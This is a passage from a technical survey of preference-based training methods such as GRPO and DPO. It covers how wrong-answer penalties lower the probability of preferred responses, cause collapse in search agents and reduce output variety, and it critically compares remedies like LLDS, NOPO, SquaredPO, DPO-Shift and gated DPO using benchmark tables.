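NTHR had the higher average in all five comparisons, but the average gives small tests as much weight as large ones. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain in average depends on the AMC test, where its score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test has 40 problems and that the model solved five more with NTHR. On two of the other four tests, the same model did slightly worse with NTHR.

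### Collapse in search agents

The problem is more serious when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer factual questions by writing a search query, reading the retrieved passages, and then searching again or answering. GRPO training in this setting often collapses, and the reward drops to zero. All four Qwen2.5 models they trained, with 3 or 7 billion parameters each, collapsed within 300 steps.

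They divide the path to collapse into three stages. At first the reward rises while the log-probability of correct answers stays flat. From about step 60 to step 120 in the run they describe, that log-probability declines slowly while the reward keeps rising, so the problem can't be detected from the reward alone. After step 120 the log-probability drops sharply, the gradients grow very large and training fails.

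Deng and colleagues call the last stage a death spiral. As the model becomes less confident, it samples less likely tokens. Pushing these tokens down produces larger gradients, which reduce the model's confidence further. They repeated the single-update test on 50 training questions at several points in a run. Between steps 120 and 140, one update lowered the log-probability of correct answers on more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers.

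According to their analysis, the fall is worse when the model gives wrong answers low probabilities and when those answers resemble correct ones. The model gives lower probabilities to what it writes after reading retrieved passages, which are text it did not write, and each additional search lowers these probabilities further. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search, and GRPO penalized that search along with the mistake that followed.

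Resemblance between correct and wrong answers is not enough on its own to make correct text less likely, because GRPO's upward and downward pushes are equal in total and cancel on text that every answer shares. The wrong answers must also have larger gradients, which unlikely tokens produce.

The collapse looks more like the effect of repeatedly pushing down likely tokens, which spreads their probability over other tokens, than like squeezing, which concentrates a model's predictions. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, rose slowly and then sharply, and the first search query eventually turned into random tokens.

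The remedy, called LLDS, adds a penalty to the GRPO loss when the model becomes less likely to repeat sampled answers with an advantage of zero or more. For each step of an answer, such as one search query, LLDS checks whether the log-probability of the whole step has fallen since sampling. If so, it penalizes the tokens whose log-probability fell. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty delayed one model's collapse from about training step 200 to step 220. At 0.2, the model was still training normally at step 500.

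The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers over seven question sets. The PPO and GRPO figures come from earlier work on the same kind of search agent, and the GRPO figures are for the best checkpoint before collapse.

| Qwen2.5 model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3% | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| 3B instruct | 32.5% | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| 7B base | 43.1% | 35.0% | 48.0% |
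| 7B instruct | 38.5% | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The 7B base model's score is 37% higher than with GRPO alone, but only 11% higher than with PPO, which is less prone to collapse. The 3B base model scored 44.0% with a variant of LLDS that penalizes final-answer tokens less. Deng and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 45.2%, although their scores work out to 41%. Much of the gain probably came from more searching, because this model had been stopping after one search and the variant encourages it to continue.

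The timing and LLDS's success both support the idea that falling probabilities cause the collapse. The evidence is not conclusive, because LLDS also limits how far the model can move in one update, which might stabilize training whatever caused the collapse. A similarly strong penalty on probability changes in either direction would have been a useful comparison.

### Training on wrong answers alone

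In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem. In one run they updated the model only on its wrong answers, although the results above might suggest pushing wrong answers down as little as possible. In a separate run they used only the correct answers.

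They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 reflects accuracy on a single attempt, while pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution at all. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256:

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
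| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |

Pushing down wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy nearly as much as GRPO did, although training never reinforced a correct answer. It also preserved success over 256 attempts, whereas training on correct answers reduced it on all three tests. The MATH result is the most reliable. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and the untrained model's 46.7% is two problems.

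Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same softmax gradient that produces squeezing. When training pushes a token down, the gradient favours alternatives that were already likely, so the model shifts to its next-best options. The push is weak on tokens with a probability close to one, which protects ordinary grammar and vocabulary, and it stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. A factor in their formula equal to the token's own probability would also make pushes on unlikely tokens very small. But the loss they trained with divides by the token's probability at sampling, which cancels that factor almost entirely.

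There is a puzzle in these results, because on fresh samples the two kinds of push have the same average effect. Suppose a model can give correct answer A with a probability of 0.5, correct answer B with 0.1 and wrong answer C with 0.4. The changes in logits for a step of size 1 are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C sampled and pushed down | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| A sampled and pushed up | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
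| B sampled and pushed up | −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Average effect, downward pushes only | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 |
| Average effect, upward pushes only | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 |

The averages match, but chance matters much more with upward pushes. B's logit falls every time the model samples A and recovers only when the model samples B, which is missing from 43% of groups of eight samples. With downward pushes, B's logit rises whenever C appears. Upward pushes also continue after the model has stopped making mistakes, and random sampling then gradually determines which correct answer remains. GRPO avoids this because the advantages are all zero when all eight answers in a group are correct, but Zhu and colleagues' training on correct answers did not. The averages match only approximately in their runs, which reuse each batch for several updates and average over tokens. Still, chance in sampling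 is a likely reason why training on correct answers so greatly reduced the model's success rate over many attempts.

The effect also depends on where the pushed text comes from. In a small simulation, Ren trained a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens on uniformly random sequences rather than the model's own samples. Upward pushes alone flattened the model's predictions, and adding equal downward pushes made them more peaked. Zhu and colleagues saw the reverse when they trained a model on its own samples. Upward pushes reduced entropy quickly, while downward pushes left it close to its original level.

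Their findings are compatible with lazy displacement because the two groups measured different things. A particular correct solution can lose probability while the total probability of correct solutions rises. The groups also agree that wrong answers are worth keeping in the training data, because removing them also lowered the average score in Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments also had more favorable conditions. The model already solved 63% of MATH problems on the first attempt, so it usually had a good alternative to a wrong answer, and no retrieved text interrupted its answers. Even so, performance declined noticeably when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps. Adding correct answers at one tenth of the normal weight prevented the decline. This version, Weighted-REINFORCE, matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and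 scored 96.7% with 256 attempts. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics, and a weaker model might have fewer good alternatives.

### How much weight wrong answers should get

When nearly every sample is wrong, downward pushes lose their advantage. If all eight answers fail, pushing them down gives the model no information about what to write instead. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called NOPO. It trains only on wrong answers but multiplies each push by the share of the group that passed the check, so a group with no passing answers has no effect.

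NOPO is meant for checks that can catch errors but cannot confirm success. A program that fails a public test is certainly wrong, while one that passes may still contain a bug. Among programs by Qwen3-4B that passed the public tests for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 21% were wrong. The table gives success rates in one attempt and in 512 for the same model:

| Training | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
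|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 / 51.1 | 26.0 / 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 / 48.5 | 29.4 / 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 / 63.6 | 26.2 / 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 / 67.0 | 25.3 / 50.9 |

These results show a trade-off, unlike Zhu and colleagues' results. GRPO was much better on the first attempt at CodeContests, while NOPO solved far more problems given many attempts. But GRPO's advantage may be narrower than it looks. When Xu and colleagues trained on CodeContests and tested on three other sets of coding problems, with 16 attempts at each problem, GRPO averaged 23.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 23.7%, and NOPO averaged 29.5%.

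Ignoring groups without a correct answer can make training worse. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares several ways of giving hard questions more weight than GRPO does. When a model was trained from scratch with reinforcement learning, one of these schemes performed worse and was less stable if it ignored groups without a correct answer. A model that almost never succeeds may lose little when training makes its failed answers less likely, whichever answers become more likely instead.

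*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to produce plausible mistakes. In the GRPO experiments, penalising near misses also did the most to hold back the probability of correct answers. Both effects arise because a near miss shares everything with a correct answer except the faulty step. That favours methods like NTHR, which lower the penalty on the shared steps and keep it on the error.

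Wang and colleagues, whose endpoint probing found that GRPO's downward pushes oppose its upward ones, tried changing the strength of the downward pushes during training. One schedule weakens them at regular intervals, another keeps them at a fixed higher or lower strength, and a third strengthens them as more groups become entirely correct. With settings chosen on separate validation data, the adjusted versions beat standard GRPO at function calling, simulated customer service and mathematics. The best strength therefore seems to depend on the task and on how often the model already succeeds.

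## Can the fall be prevented, and does preventing it give a better model?

GRPO remedies change how strongly training pushes down parts of a wrong answer. Most DPO remedies also adjust how strongly training pushes responses up or down, and several keep the preferred response from losing much probability. It is much less clear that the resulting models write better answers.

### What a loss can change

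Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that a loss has only two numbers to work with. If it depends on nothing but the log-probabilities of the two responses, a training step on one pair moves the parameters by a multiple of

$$d^+ g^+ - d^- g^-,$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before. The model and the data fix these gradients, and the loss sets the weights $d^+$ and $d^-$. In DPO the two weights are always equal.

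When the two gradients point in similar directions, the preferred response holds steady or rises while the rejected one falls only if

$$\frac{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}{\|g^+\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d^+}{d^-} \;\le\; \frac{\|g^-\|^2}{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}.$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. An earlier example had squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, so its band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. The table keeps the downward weight at 1 and varies the upward weight:

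| Upward weight | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −2.75 | +2.75 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 1.8 | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

Whenever DPO would lower the preferred response's probability, increasing the upward weight to protect that response slows the growth of the margin, which DPO optimizes. This happens because $g^+$ is then closer to $g^-$ than to the direction that widens the margin. The band covers only one small step on one pair, and it does not determine which other responses gain or lose probability.

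### Anchoring the preferred response

The oldest remedy adds an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

The anchor term raises $d^+$ by the constant $\lambda$ and leaves $d^-$ unchanged. DPO's weights shrink as the margin widens, so the anchor becomes stronger relative to them during training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the ratio $d^+/d^-$ rises from 1.2 at a margin of zero to 2.3 at a margin of 25. A fixed $\lambda$ can therefore be too weak early in training and too strong later. Chen and colleagues found that the anchor was too strong in contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a loss that drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. CPO often pushed the ratio to the top of the band or beyond, and both responses became more likely.

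DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, applies extra force only when the preferred response needs it. Let $u^+$ and $u^-$ be the two responses' gains in log-probability over the reference model, so that the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(u^+ - u^-))$. DPO-Positive changes it to

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(u^+ - u^- - \lambda\max(0, -u^+)\big)\Big).$$

The added penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Once it becomes less likely, the ratio of the upward weight to the downward weight jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda$. This pushes the response's probability strongly back toward its reference value but doesn't guarantee that it stays there, because training on other pairs can lower it too.

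### Changing the penalty

Pipano and colleagues designed SquaredPO to remove the optimum at which every training response has at most $1/e$ of its reference probability. They replaced the function $t\log t$ in the KL penalty with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where a response has exactly its reference probability. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta e^{-u^+}u^+ - \beta e^{-u^-}u^-\Big).$$

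This is DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, which grows as the response becomes less likely. The effective $\beta$ doubles when a response's probability halves, and it grows 148-fold when the log-probability falls by 5.

The growing $\beta$ also nearly stops the rejected response's probability from falling once it is low enough. At the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.01$, if the preferred response is at its reference value and the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 6, the downward push is less than a millionth of DPO's because the loss is already almost zero. The preferred response's rise is limited too. The product $e^{-u}u$ is largest at $u = 1$, so the loss starts to push the preferred response back down once it is more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model. SquaredPO is therefore better suited to holding the preferred response in place than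 to making it much more likely.

In the four-pass run on Reddit summaries, preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 4.21% kept falling in every later pass under SquaredPO, compared with 99.63% under DPO. For Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 1.64% under SquaredPO and 35.57% under DPO.

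### Weakening the downward push

Instead of strengthening the upward push, one can weaken the other. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's gain by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(u^+ - f\,u^-)\big).$$

They prove that, compared with one step of DPO, the preferred response gains an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$. In the example above, $f = 0.8$ holds the preferred response steady and reduces the margin's growth from 3 to 2.2. At $f = 0.5$ the preferred response rises by 1.5, but the rejected one also rises, by 0.5. The method helps only when the inner product is positive, which Yang and colleagues found for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They also tried $f = 1.05$, which slightly strengthens the downward push, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

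DPO-Shift applies the same factor to every pair. Mouiche and Bahi instead replace $f$ with a gate, which weakens the push only in the valleys described earlier:

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 50$. A typical token probability of 0.2 gives a gate of 0.99, so training proceeds almost as in DPO. At 0.1 the gate is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08.

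The gate also keeps the upward push from shrinking as much. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's margin of 35 multiplies both pushes by 0.03. A gate of 0.1 lowers the effective margin to −1, which makes the upward push about 18 times as strong. The downward push is also somewhat stronger than DPO's at that point, so the gate helps mainly by changing the ratio between the two.

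Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on Pythia-410M with the Anthropic-HH data. The figures are changes in log-probability from the SFT model, and "unrelated" covers responses that belong to neither side of the pair:

| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
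| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed target. It did almost as well as the gate, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from stopping the margin's growth. The methods that protected the preferred response all ended with a margin of about 8, so a fairer test would compare them with DPO when its margin was the same size. DPO-Shift had a small effect, probably because the chosen $f$ was mild, since the DPO-Shift paper reports large shifts with strong damping. The gate's advantage over plain DPO carried over to other models. Preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, although in LLaMA-7B they had hardly fallen under DPO.

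Chen and colleagues set the ratio directly. Their method, reward calibration, estimates the lengths of both gradients at each step and rescales the pushes so that

$$\frac{d^+}{d^-} = \frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|},$$

which is the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, or 1.5 in the example. To save time it uses only the gradients of the output layer or the last trainable layers, and it smooths the estimates over many steps. A training run on Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

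Some newer losses need less correction because they score the two responses separately. In DIL-BCE, for example, the downward weight is $\sigma(u^-)$, which starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.007 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5, regardless of what happens to the preferred response. In the runs Chen and colleagues present, this loss usually stayed within the band without correction. However, separate scoring is not enough by itself, since DDRO, which also scores the responses separately, left the band in Pythia-2.8B.

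### Preparing the model or the data differently

Ren and Sutherland leave the DPO loss unchanged but run the preceding SFT stage on both the preferred and the rejected responses. This makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO begins, which weakens the squeezing effect described earlier. It does not necessarily protect the preferred response, whose probability fell slightly further than under plain DPO in the comparison above.

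Razin and colleagues' filter, which removes the pairs with the highest CHES scores, also leaves the loss unchanged, but it discards data. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use pairs that the model barely distinguishes. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the weights of the output layer and records one bit for each, showing whether the change made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines these bits to estimate a direction that does both. A change that widens the gap by making both responses less likely fails this test, even though it would reduce the DPO loss.

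### Better answers, or less damage from overtraining?

The SquaredPO experiments show what a remedy for displacement can and cannot achieve. Pipano and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from each trained model with those of the model they started from. They also tested χPO, an earlier loss whose penalty is lowest when a response has 57% of its reference probability, between DPO's 37% and SquaredPO's 100%. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won:

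| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

After four passes, the three losses rank in the order the theory predicts, and DPO had badly damaged the model while SquaredPO had not. But the best result in the table is DPO after one pass, although its lead is within the margin of error. Developers who stopped DPO then would have gained nothing from SquaredPO here. The two were also practically equal on general chat benchmarks after one pass, scoring 7.924 and 7.925 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades. The researchers used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning might improve SquaredPO's results. The dataset may also have been poorly suited to showing gains, because no method beat the starting model by more than two points.

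Reward calibration similarly helped most where plain DPO had gone wrong and made little difference elsewhere. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, but most other losses reached about 36% without it. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had worked normally, the gain was 0.5 points. The large gain on Mistral-7B may be overstated, because part of DPO's failure there may lie in the evaluation. Without calibration, DPO and DDRO had identical scores on three benchmarks, two of them close to random guessing. Yet DPO solved as many grade-school mathematics problems as the models that had not failed, which is unlikely for a badly damaged model.

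The best evidence that a remedy improves open-ended answers comes from judged comparisons. On Pythia-2.8B, the calibrated version of DPO won 70.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Ren and Sutherland compared their extended SFT with ordinary SFT, with the same amount of DPO after each:

| Passes of DPO | Wins according to ChatGPT | Wins according to Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
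| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the extended model was slightly worse, as one would expect after training on rejected answers. It then moved ahead, although the two judges differed by up to 14 points on how far. Comparing the models after equal numbers of passes cannot show whether the extended model is better or only deteriorates more slowly. If ordinary DPO peaked after two passes, the extended model's 69% at four passes would partly reflect the decline of the model trained with ordinary DPO.

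The evidence for gating from judged comparisons is weaker. Mouiche and Bahi report that gated models had win rates between 52% and 68.7% in 32 comparisons. All 32 used the same 30 prompts, so the results are far from independent, and with one judgment per prompt, each win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

### When a higher probability does not help

An early study suggests that the fall in the preferred response's probability is not itself the problem. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability of preferred answers with the quality of what models wrote. Higher probabilities went with better recall of facts, but they did not reliably improve performance and sometimes made it worse. A slightly lower probability tended to come with more varied output and better results on unfamiliar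 prompts.

DPO-Shift allows a more controlled check, because a single number sets the strength of the remedy. The stronger the damping, the more probable the preferred responses became. MT-Bench scores did not follow:

| | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO ($f = 1$) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
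| $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |

The strongest damping gave the worst scores of any preference training, probably because the models learned little about what to avoid. The best fixed setting for Llama, $f = 0.9$, scored 0.23 higher than DPO, but changing $f$ from 0.9 to 0.95 changed the score by 0.29, so differences of this size may be noise. For Qwen, no fixed setting beat DPO, though raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave a score of 7.04.

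The results at $f = 0.95$ show most clearly that probability can rise without a gain in quality. Yang and colleagues report that this setting cut the model's perplexity on preferred test responses from 19.0 under DPO to 4.5. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, which therefore rose from 0.05 to 0.22. Displacement research tracks this probability, but the setting that raised it so much brought no gain on MT-Bench for either model. DPO-Shift did beat DPO in a separate test where the judge also saw the preferred response and considered how closely each answer matched it. That test partly rewards a model for being likely to write the preferred response, so it can't show that DPO-Shift's answers are better in other ways.

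### Twenty losses on one benchmark

In most of these studies, researchers test their own method against a few others, under settings they chose. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 related losses, five times each, and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. None of the 19 losses did significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO.

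| Loss | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| DPOP (presumably DPO-Positive) | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 |

The test could easily have missed a useful improvement. Because Li made 19 comparisons, a difference counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0026. With five runs of each loss, and both losses varying as much as DPO did, a difference would have to be about 6 points to reach that threshold. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but with a standard deviation of 2.3, that would take about 80 runs of each loss, even at the usual threshold of 0.05. The gains for ORPO and DPOP had p-values of 0.013 and 0.019, which is suggestive evidence that they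 are real.

The five runs were also not fully independent, because a software fault gave many of them the same order of training data. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, every run ended with exactly the same loss value. Li later fixed the fault and retrained some models three times. The three IPO runs then scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and the three DPO runs between 48.2% and 49.6%. That looks like a real difference on this task, but it did not hold at 7 billion parameters, where DPO scored 83.9% and IPO 81.4%. SimPO, the worst loss function in the small model, scored highest at that size, with 85.8%.

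The ranking at 1.5 billion parameters is consistent with the idea that anchoring helps. ORPO includes an SFT term, DPO-Positive penalizes a fall in the preferred response's probability, and IPO and Cal-DPO aim at fixed targets. But Li measured accuracy, not the probability of the preferred responses, so it is a guess that anchoring explains the ranking. Plain SFT on reference solutions scored 54.4% in the corrected runs, higher than any of the 20 preference losses, which suggests that imitating correct solutions was most of what the task required. The differences also nearly disappeared on a harder set of mathematics problems, where five methods, including SFT and DPO, scored within 0.54 points of each other. Much of the gap on GSM8K may therefore reflect answer format rather than reasoning.

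### Few acceptable answers, or many

Differences in how many good answers a prompt has may help reconcile these results. An open-ended request has many good answers, so a large fall in the probability of one preferred response can easily be benign, in the sense described earlier. That would explain why large changes in this probability had so little effect on chat scores.

Mathematics leaves less room for variation, at least in the final answer, and the SFT term has clearly helped there. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-chat on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. After one round, it solved 73.1% of GSM8K problems with the SFT term and 61.8% with DPO alone. Refusals are similar, because a model can word a refusal in many ways but every compliant answer is a failure. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term and the CHES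 filter both helped there too.

An anchor protects the responses it covers, but a model also has other tasks to do. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model eight times on questions about company filings, using DPO with an SFT term and log-probabilities averaged per token. The preferred responses stayed about as likely as before. The rejected ones became much less likely, and their fall accounted for more than 96% of the margin. A typical rejected token became about a million times less likely in the 4-bit number format used for training, and about 400 times less likely in a more precise 16-bit format.

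Yuan then tested three tasks with one correct answer per question:

| Task | Change in accuracy | Change in the correct answer's log-probability, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | −0.55 points | −0.15 |
| Write a structured search command | −3.52 points | −1.04 |
| Choose one of five labels | −30 points | −1.47 |

The model lost the most on the labelling task, which none of the preference pairs covered. In about two thirds of the pairs, the preferred response was an analysis of around 200 words, so the model may have learned a style that doesn't suit a one-label answer. The SFT term could have contributed to the loss, since it trained the model directly on those long responses. Yuan did not train a model without the term, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effect of the downward push.

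## Does pushing responses down make a model's output less varied?

After training, a model can still give its preferred responses high probability but lose many of the other good answers it once gave. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers five requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke each time. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model settles on one or a few typical outputs even though many would be acceptable. Pushing down rejected responses may contribute to mode collapse, but so may the RLHF objective and the tastes of the people who judge the pairs. Most studies compare models before and after training, which cannot separate these causes.

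### How researchers measure variety

Variety within one prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it answers the same prompt many times. Variety across prompts is how much its answers to different prompts differ, so a model that names the hero of every story Amelia has little of it. Variety across models is how much different models' answers to the same prompt differ. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety both within and across prompts, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) recount in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

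The usual way to measure variety is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the average cosine similarity of all pairs of answers from 1. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers, so 16 identical answers score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16. Other measures count distinct word sequences or use a classifier to check whether answers contradict one another.

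These measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories by the base version of Olmo 3 with stories by its reasoning version. The reasoning version's wording was more varied, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar to each other, with embedding variety falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

The model's probabilities also provide a measure of variety. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 2.8 for options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging the entropy over the tokens of an answer before taking the exponential gives the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025) compares the branching factors of base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks from exam questions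 to news and stories. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on the same work, reports that alignment concentrates probability sharply near the start of an answer. The aligned models had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot show which kind caused this concentration.

### What the downward push does by itself

The earlier example with four options, at 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, shows that pushing a response down can reduce or increase variety. The effective number of options starts at 2.65. It falls to 2.28 after one step against the least likely option, because of the squeezing effect, but rises to 2.96 if the step is against the most likely option instead.

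The effect on variety should therefore depend on how likely the rejected responses were initially. The best test of the downward push alone is still Zhu and colleagues' negative-only training. It preserved success over many attempts, but this was shown only on mathematics and with the model's own samples. None of the studies below runs the equivalent test for DPO, which would remove the downward push and keep everything else the same.

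### An objective that magnifies small differences

The RLHF objective can favour a narrow model regardless of how training reaches the optimum. As shown earlier, when one answer's reward is higher than another's by $d$, its odds against the other are multiplied by $\exp(d/\beta)$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this factor becomes extreme when the penalty is weak. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, a difference of only 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$, so an answer with a slightly higher reward gets nearly all the probability.

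A stronger penalty favors answers that are already likely under the reference model. In one of the paper's examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer answer has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when the penalty's strength, $\beta$, is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The higher-reward answer is more likely only when $\beta$ is below that value.

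If two answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. If one solution was 15 times as likely as another, it remains so at every $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. The unchanged odds explain why reinforcement learning may fail to bring out rare correct solutions, but not why a model would lose variety it already had among correct ones. For that to happen, the solutions must earn different rewards, or random sampling must happen to favor some of them, as described earlier.

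Human preferences create such differences in reward. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a choice between two responses. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer it. If the reference probabilities are equal, an even split among raters stays even, but at $\beta = 0.1$ an 80–20 split becomes odds of $4^{10}$, about a million to one. Even 55% support becomes a probability of 88% at $\beta = 0.1$ and near certainty at $\beta = 0.01$.

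The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that resists the loss of variety, so Slocum and colleagues are misleading when they attribute the loss to it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) pointed out that training on reward alone makes the distribution collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward. At the usual settings, the penalty is too weak to preserve the raters' disagreement.

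This argument does not depend on pushing responses down, because a method that reached the same optimum only by pushing responses up would produce a model with equally little variety in its output.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose a cause in the data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the reference model. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

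$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

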